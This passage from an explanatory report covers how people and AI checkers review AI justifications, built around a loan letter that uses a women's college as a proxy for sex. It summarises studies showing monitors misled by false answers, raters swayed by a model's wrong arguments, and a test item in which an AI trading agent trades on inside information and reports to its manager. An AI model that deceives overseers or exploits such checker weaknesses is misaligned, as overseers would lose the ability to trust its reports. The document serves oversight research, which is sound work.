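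A check on a premise is useful only if it could count against the premise. Recalculating the debt ratio in the woman's file is one such check. For the college, the reviewer could ask what share of its graduates are women, because the answer determines whether the rule applies.

People who knew Python better fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

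An obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task where the tests had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task without defects came in between. The second group had only six people, so the contrast may be exaggerated. Still, a bank shouldn't assume that one flagged letter will keep a reviewer alert for the rest of the day, which is another reason to keep seeding cases.

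### Rejecting or correcting

Once a reviewer has flagged a premise, she can send the justification back with or without an explanation. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, compared the two in medicine. They had AI systems work through patients' cases in stages, recommending tests and treatments as new results arrived. In the cases from a Chinese hospital, 55.2% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included a decision with moderate or severe potential for harm.

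The researchers then returned to the first serious error in a run and continued from that point. In one version, they told the system only that its decision had not been accepted and that it should reconsider. In another, they gave it a *structured correction* that described the problem, the right action and the reason for it. For 150 errors, clinicians rated the results without knowing which version they were reading.

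| Result | Bare rejection | Structured correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original error resolved at the next decision | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Error resolved, and the next decision defensible and safe | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| New, unrelated safety problem within two decisions | 19.7% | 30.2% |

Corrections fixed about three times as many errors, and they worked equally well when written in ordinary prose (72.6%), so a reviewer doesn't need a special form. But new problems followed corrections more often, by 10.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 19.1), so the difference may be quite small.

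The corrections themselves were rarely at fault. Of the new problems that followed a correction, 21% involved claims that the latest evidence didn't support, compared with 13% after a bare rejection. Chen, Jiang and colleagues think the systems kept applying a correction after the patient's situation had changed.

This experiment tested how AI systems respond to feedback on wrong clinical decisions. It didn't test how well people give feedback, or cover prohibited premises. Its main lesson probably carries over to the bank because a reviewer's rejection without an explanation is even more ambiguous there. A system told only that its refusal at 52% was unacceptable might wrongly approve the loan, or keep the refusal and replace the college with "educational background". The reviewer should write that the college stands in for sex, that the policy forbids this, and that the system should decide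 again from the applicant's debts and income. She should add that the refusal may be correct.

She then has to review the new letter from step 1, since the system may have used another proxy, such as membership of a women's sports club. She should also check that the correction still matches the file. If the applicant has since paid off a loan and her debts have fallen to 44%, a system that repeats the correction's reasoning about 52% would refuse someone who now qualifies.

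### Second reviewers, pay and records

A second reviewer catches some of what the first misses, but the gain depends on how the bank combines their answers. Suppose two reviewers check 1,000 letters, 20 of which contain an impermissible premise. Each reviewer has the 60% hit rate and 10% false-alarm rate of the invented example, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Impermissible premises caught | Sound letters wrongly flagged |
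|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 12 of 20 | 98 of 980 |
| Flag if either reviewer flags | About 17 | About 186 |
| Flag only if both flag | About 7 | About 10 |

The real gain from "either" would be smaller, because two reviewers' mistakes are rarely independent. If neither knows that the college admits only women, both will miss the same thing. The bank would gain more by pairing people who know different things, such as a credit officer and someone from compliance.

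Experienced people can also disagree about what counts as a fault. In Chen, Jiang and colleagues' study, ten annotators with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 errors. Their agreement on whether a decision carried moderate or severe potential harm was only 0.16 on Fleiss' kappa, which is read like Cohen's. For the main results, the researchers used the middle of three scores and sent decisions with widely differing scores to a senior physician, along with a random 10% of the rest. A bank needs this random check too, because two reviewers who both overlook a premise will appear to agree.

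There is little evidence on whether pay improves accuracy. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, telling people about a possible £6 bonus had no significant effect on their accuracy, but the bonus depended on whether an AI model improved by imitating their questions, not on whether their answers were right. In the second experiment, later recruits could earn $15 for each correct answer. They got about 75% right, compared with about 73% for earlier recruits, but the researchers had also changed the instructions and hadn't randomly assigned people to the two payment schemes.

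Showing people their results looks more promising. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants how they had done after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Participants were better at choosing what to check in the second round, though they didn't check more often. Practice may explain part of the rise, since everyone received the feedback.

A bank can give useful feedback on premises only if its reviewers record their reasons. Lumbroso points to a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges used their discretion differently by race for defendants with identical risk scores. The judges didn't have to record their grounds in a form others could assess, so the pattern emerged only from a later statistical analysis of many cases. If the bank's log shows only "approved" or "rejected", an auditor can't tell a reviewer who struck out the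 college from one who never noticed it. The log should therefore record which premises the reviewer removed, under which rule, and what she found when she applied the removal test.

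## Adding AI checkers to human review

The bank's second reviewer could be an *AI checker*, a model that looks for faults in another model's output or reasoning. A checker can read every letter, and it may identify women's colleges that a credit officer wouldn't recognize. But it helps only if it finds the impermissible premise and the human reviewer uses the finding well.

### People corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes

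Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters. The 3,957 items came from eight datasets and ranged from factual questions to transcripts in which an AI system might be deceiving someone. At least three people rated each item in each condition, and their most common answer was used as the group's answer.

In one condition, raters had no help. In a second, they saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order, with a short argument for each. In the third, Gemini 3 Flash split the item into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater.

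| Help | Accuracy on all items | Accuracy on items the model got wrong by itself |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 36.7% (Sonnet's errors), 36.2% (Gemini's errors) |
| List of answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but only because two large effects nearly cancelled out. Sonnet by itself answered 65.3% of the items correctly, so in 1,000 items it would be right on 653 and wrong on 347. The published rates imply these results for the raters:

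| Correct answers per 1,000 items | No help | Sonnet's list |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right (653 items) | 498 | 546 |
| Sonnet wrong (347 items) | 127 | 71 |
| All items | 625 | 617 |

With the list, people gained 48 correct answers where Sonnet was right and lost 56 where it was wrong. For a bank, the gain doesn't make up for the loss. The bank already has the system's answers, so reviewers help only by correcting the wrong ones, and the list removed almost half of their 127 corrections.

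Shi and colleagues collected data for each condition in a separate study, and their records don't show that they assigned raters at random, so differences between the raters may explain part of the change. On two datasets, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they helped people. But the fall was similar for both kinds of help, at 16 and 14 percentage points.

Offering alternative answers didn't protect raters much. When Sonnet preferred a wrong answer but the list also included the right one, raters choosing from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a dataset about deception and 16% on a dataset about which of two replies a user preferred. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so its arguments probably persuaded them.

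A bank might try to keep people independent by sending them only the cases that an AI checker is unsure about. A rule that always picked whichever of Sonnet and the unassisted group was right would have scored 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tested 260 set-ups for choosing between people and models. Even with the best rule for each set-up picked in hindsight, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. One rule, based on how consistently a model answered, kept Sonnet's wrong answer on 39 unsafe household plans that people had judged correctly, because Sonnet had given the same answer five times out of five.

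### Bias, unsafe plans and insider tips

None of the eight datasets includes a task where raters look for a prohibited premise in a justification for a correct outcome, but three include tasks similar enough to be useful.

Shi and colleagues built one dataset of 120 questions from legislation and medical sources to test whether a judge knows when it is right to treat groups of people differently. On the 58 questions held back for testing, the group scored 37.9% alone, 69.0% with Sonnet's list and 72.4% with Gemini's smaller questions. Sonnet alone scored 84.5%, so the raters would have been more accurate if they had copied its answers. The help probably raised their accuracy because the models knew rules they didn't. Only 13 people rated the questions without help, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but it suggests that a checker could do a lot for a reviewer who doesn't know the lending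 rules.

In a second dataset, people judged whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it. They were already good at spotting danger without help, with 89.7% accuracy on detailed unsafe plans. Accuracy on those plans fell to 81.2% with the list and 84.9% with the smaller questions, although accuracy on safe plans rose. The unassisted group was again small, at 11 people.

The third is the closest to the bank's problem. In some items, an AI trading agent buys shares after receiving inside information, a prohibited reason for a trade, and then tells its manager what information it used. Raters had to judge whether the report was deceptive, not whether the reason was permitted. Unassisted raters correctly judged 31 reports honest that Sonnet had wrongly called deceptive, and made the opposite mistake on only two. In one example, the agent's report disclosed the inside information,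 and all three unassisted raters judged it honest. All three raters who saw Sonnet's list called it deceptive, although they were less confident than the unassisted raters.

The smaller questions could also steer people. For one item about two chatbot replies, Gemini filled in several sub-answers that all favoured the same reply. All three raters who saw them chose that reply, while the three unassisted raters correctly chose the other. This is another reason not to let a model fill in the policy column of the premise list. Splitting a task can also produce questions that miss what the task was meant to check. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which this kind of help failed completely at detecting deception, because the smaller questions were about the topic of a conversation and not about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Similarly, a reviewer could easily answer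 "Did she attend the college?" and "Do its graduates repay late?" without considering whether the letter may use the answers.

Shi and colleagues think giving people evidence without a verdict is more promising, because an earlier fact-checking experiment found that raters relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results but not its conclusion. The bank's checker could report that the college admits only women, attach the college's admissions page, and leave the reviewer to apply the rule.

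### Telling a checker the right answer

AI checkers are also affected by knowing the outcome. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had eight models check 237 solutions that three leading models had written to 79 very hard physics questions. None of the errors were planted. The researchers used labels from physicists and other AI models to identify the first false step in each flawed solution. In 24 solutions, the answer was right but the reasoning contained a false step. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that right answers with invalid reasoning are common, especially on harder problems.

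Each checker judged the solutions with and without the official answer. When a flawed solution had a wrong answer, seeing the official answer raised the share that checkers caught from about 65% to 95%. When a flawed solution had the right answer, the share went from 52% to 44%, and the 95% confidence interval for this change runs from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3. The study therefore gives no sign that the official answer helped in these cases, but it doesn't establish that it did harm.

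Only two of the 24 right answers depended on a faulty argument. In the others, the solution later repaired the error, or the error was a slip or a side claim that didn't affect the answer. This limits what the study can show about serious flaws, but the college is also a side claim, so the results for side claims are relevant to it. On the seven solutions with a false side claim, checkers caught the error about 45% of the time without the official answer and 38% with it.

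A bank choosing a checker could easily misread such results. A program that only compared final answers with the official ones would have scored 88.8% on *balanced accuracy*, the average of the hit rate and the share of sound solutions passed. It would have outscored all eight checkers working without the official answer, yet missed all 24 flawed solutions with right answers. When Yeadon and colleagues looked only at solutions with right answers, the checkers averaged 58.6% without the official answer and 59.7% with it, where guessing would score 50%. The bank should therefore ask suppliers for separate results on cases with right outcomes.

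The researchers then told seven of the checkers that the wrong answers in 82 solutions were known to be correct. The checkers' flagging rate for these solutions was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a checker given no answer had correctly identified the first false step. When told that the wrong answer was correct, the checkers passed the solution in 98 of those cases. Stronger models weren't more resistant. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the solutions when given no answer and 19% when given the false one.

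False information also led checkers to find faults that weren't there. When Yeadon and colleagues presented a wrong answer as the correct one for each of 50 sound solutions, the share flagged as faulty rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the new flags, the checker blamed a particular step in the reasoning rather than the conclusion. A checker told that a refusal was a mistake might similarly invent a fault in a sound letter.

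The bank should have the checker judge the premises before it learns whether anyone has confirmed the outcome, and should keep the checker's first flags. When Yeadon and colleagues showed checkers the official answer after their verdicts, the checkers withdrew some correct flags on solutions that had reached the right answer. They did so 19 percentage points more often than when they were simply asked to reconsider.

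The experiment supports the premise-first order only for models, because it had no human reviewers. It also doesn't show that the bank should hide the letter's decision from the checker, because the checkers could see the answer each solution reached. In a separate test, they saw one step at a time with the later steps hidden and did slightly worse, but they also had less context and had to make many more judgements.

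### Why more checkers may add little

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, compared single AI checkers with a group of six, using records of AI agents retrieving test results and placing orders in a simulated hospital system. She planted one fault in each of 416 records, and six open models judged each faulty record and its correct original separately. The score was the share of faulty records flagged minus the share of originals flagged. The best single model scored 0.81, and all six together scored about 0.85.

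Six models added so little because they tended to miss the same faults. On average, each model caught 84% of the faults. A majority of at least four flagged 87%, but would have flagged about 94% if the models' mistakes had been independent.

Majority voting can make detection worse when a fault is hard to see. On records where the agent reported a value that contradicted the patient's data, individual models caught 49% of the faults on average, but a majority vote caught only 35%. Suppose that each of six checkers has a 40% chance of recognising the college as a proxy for sex, and that their mistakes are independent. A majority of at least four would flag it only about 18% of the time, so the bank would detect the proxy more often with a single checker.

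Ghafouri also wrote a different kind of checker, which helped more. This program compared each record with fixed rules, such as which laboratory result an agent must look up before ordering a drug.

| Planted fault | Caught by the rule-based program | Caught by a majority of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped a required laboratory check | 100% | 95% |
| Reported a value that contradicts the data | 70% | 35% |
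| Changed the unit of a dose or value | 30% | 100% |
| Used the wrong medical code | 0% | 100% |
| All eight kinds of fault | 71% | 87% |

Together, the program and the majority caught 97%. Adding people may help in a similar way. In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet's results correlated more closely with Gemini's (0.60) than the unassisted group's results did with the models' (0.41). A reviewer who hasn't seen the checker's answer may therefore add more than a second model would.

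When the agent skips the laboratory check, its action may be right but rests on something close to an unsupported premise. It places an order on the assumption that, for example, the patient's potassium is low, without checking the level. The benchmark's own grader passed all 38 records with this fault because it didn't check for the missing step. The fault also occurred in runs that hadn't been altered. Among 587 such runs that the grader had accepted, the rule-based program flagged nine in which the agent correctly placed no order but hadn't retrieved the result that would have justified the decision.

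The information given to the models mattered far more than how Ghafouri worded their instructions. With only the agent's final answer, they couldn't detect faults that left it unchanged, even though they flagged 56% of correct records. Adding the hospital system's actual data to the list of the agent's actions raised the score by 0.39. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't improve the overall score, and it lowered the score for misreported values by 0.18. The bank's checker has to read the letter because that is what it is checking, but it also needs the applicant's file.

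Ghafouri read 40 explanations in which a model had passed a faulty record. In nine of them, the model identified a reported value that contradicted the data but still classified the record as safe. A bank that logs only the checker's verdicts would lose such observations, so the reviewer should see them too.

The models in this study were open and much smaller than the leading commercial models, which may do better. Even so, false warnings would remain a problem when faults are rare. If 1% of records were faulty, only about a quarter of the warnings from the best model tested would be correct, and reviewers may stop reading them carefully.

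### Critique and debate

In *critique*, one model points out faults in another's output and a person decides whether the criticism is right. In *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers to a judge, who may be a person. Both methods rely on objections being easier to assess than to think of. For example, a reviewer who wouldn't have thought to look up the college can confirm in a minute that it admits only women.

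Shi and colleagues describe the results so far as mixed. CriticGPT, a model that criticises computer code, made individuals better at the task, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. Debate has helped mainly when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. The bank's case would meet that condition if the model knows about the college and the reviewer doesn't. But these studies dealt with bugs in code and questions that have right answers, so they don't show whether a critic would help people reject a premise that is true but prohibited.

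Debate could even mislead the reviewer about such a premise. The model defending the letter can truthfully argue that the college's graduates repay late more often, and cite the data, which leaves the opposing model no factual error to expose. A reviewer who decides which side has the better evidence may well choose the defender, so the bank would have to ask a narrower question, such as whether the policy permits this reason.

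A narrow question should also help the critic. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, the AI systems that overlooked planted flaws were writing general reviews. A critic that is given one premise at a time, along with the written rule, is less likely to fill its review with comments about tone.

The reviewer may also assume that a justification is acceptable because the checker didn't flag it. To guard against this, she could record her own flags before she sees the checker's, and the bank could keep every flag from either of them until somebody has ruled on it. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether people should judge before seeing AI advice. People often abandoned their first judgements in the trial with heart sounds, but if the bank keeps the reviewer's first flags, she can't erase them by changing her mind.

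### What a proof checker can verify

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language and have software check every step, so they don't have to argue about whether an inference is valid. If every step passes, the conclusion follows from the assumptions. But people still have to check that the assumptions are acceptable and that the definitions mean what everyone thinks they mean.

The refusal at 52% is simple enough to treat this way. The premises are that the bank refuses anyone whose debts exceed 45% of their income, and that this applicant's debts are 52% of hers. To test whether the refusal follows, the software adds the statement that the bank does *not* refuse her and looks for a situation where all three statements are true. There is none, so the refusal follows. A set of premises S entails a conclusion C, written S ⊨ C, exactly when the premises in S and "not C" cannot all be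 true together.

The software also accepts the argument when the letter's statements about the college are added. It can carry out the removal test perfectly, but it doesn't check whether the college is a permissible premise. It also needs a separate check for contradictions. If the premises included debts of both 52% and 40% for her, they could never all be true, so by this test they would entail any conclusion.

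Translating ordinary language into logic introduces errors of its own. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) checked step-by-step arguments that people had written for logic problems that already had logical versions. They used a language model to translate the steps into logic and a program called Z3 to test whether each step followed from the premises its writer had cited. Only 202 of 386 arguments passed every check.

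Z3 rejected 230 steps, but 191 of them followed once it could use all of the problem's premises, so the writers' mistake in those was citing too few premises or the wrong ones. Ansari and Liza examined the other 39 by hand and found 21 errors by the writers, 11 translation errors and 7 errors in the collection's own logical versions. A bank using such software would therefore have to investigate each rejected step before concluding that the letter was at fault.

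A pass isn't completely reliable either. In a sample of 50 steps that had passed, four translations didn't match the original sentence. One kind of mismatch was translating "A or B" as "A or B, but not both". Another 143 of the 1,514 steps had no usable translation, mostly because the problem's logical vocabulary couldn't express what the person had written. Z3 could read the logical versions of 763 problems in the collection, but in 354 of them the premises didn't support the official answer.

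Lending policies are harder to translate than these short puzzles, which were written for logical analysis. The 45% limit is easy because it is a number, but before translating "any feature that almost only one sex has", somebody must decide what share counts as "almost only" and which data to use. Regulation B's proxy rule now depends on what the lender intended, which the applicant's file can't establish. Policy writers also often choose words such as "reasonable" and "relevant" deliberately so that people can deal with cases nobody foresaw, and defining those words precisely enough to make a rule checkable would change what it means.

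Checking entailment doesn't show whether the premises are permitted, but the bank can automate part of the check for permitted premises with its register. Software can reject any premise that isn't in the register, including the college, without having to detect that the college stands in for sex. However, something has to match each sentence in a letter to an entry, and a language model doing this might wrongly match the college to one.
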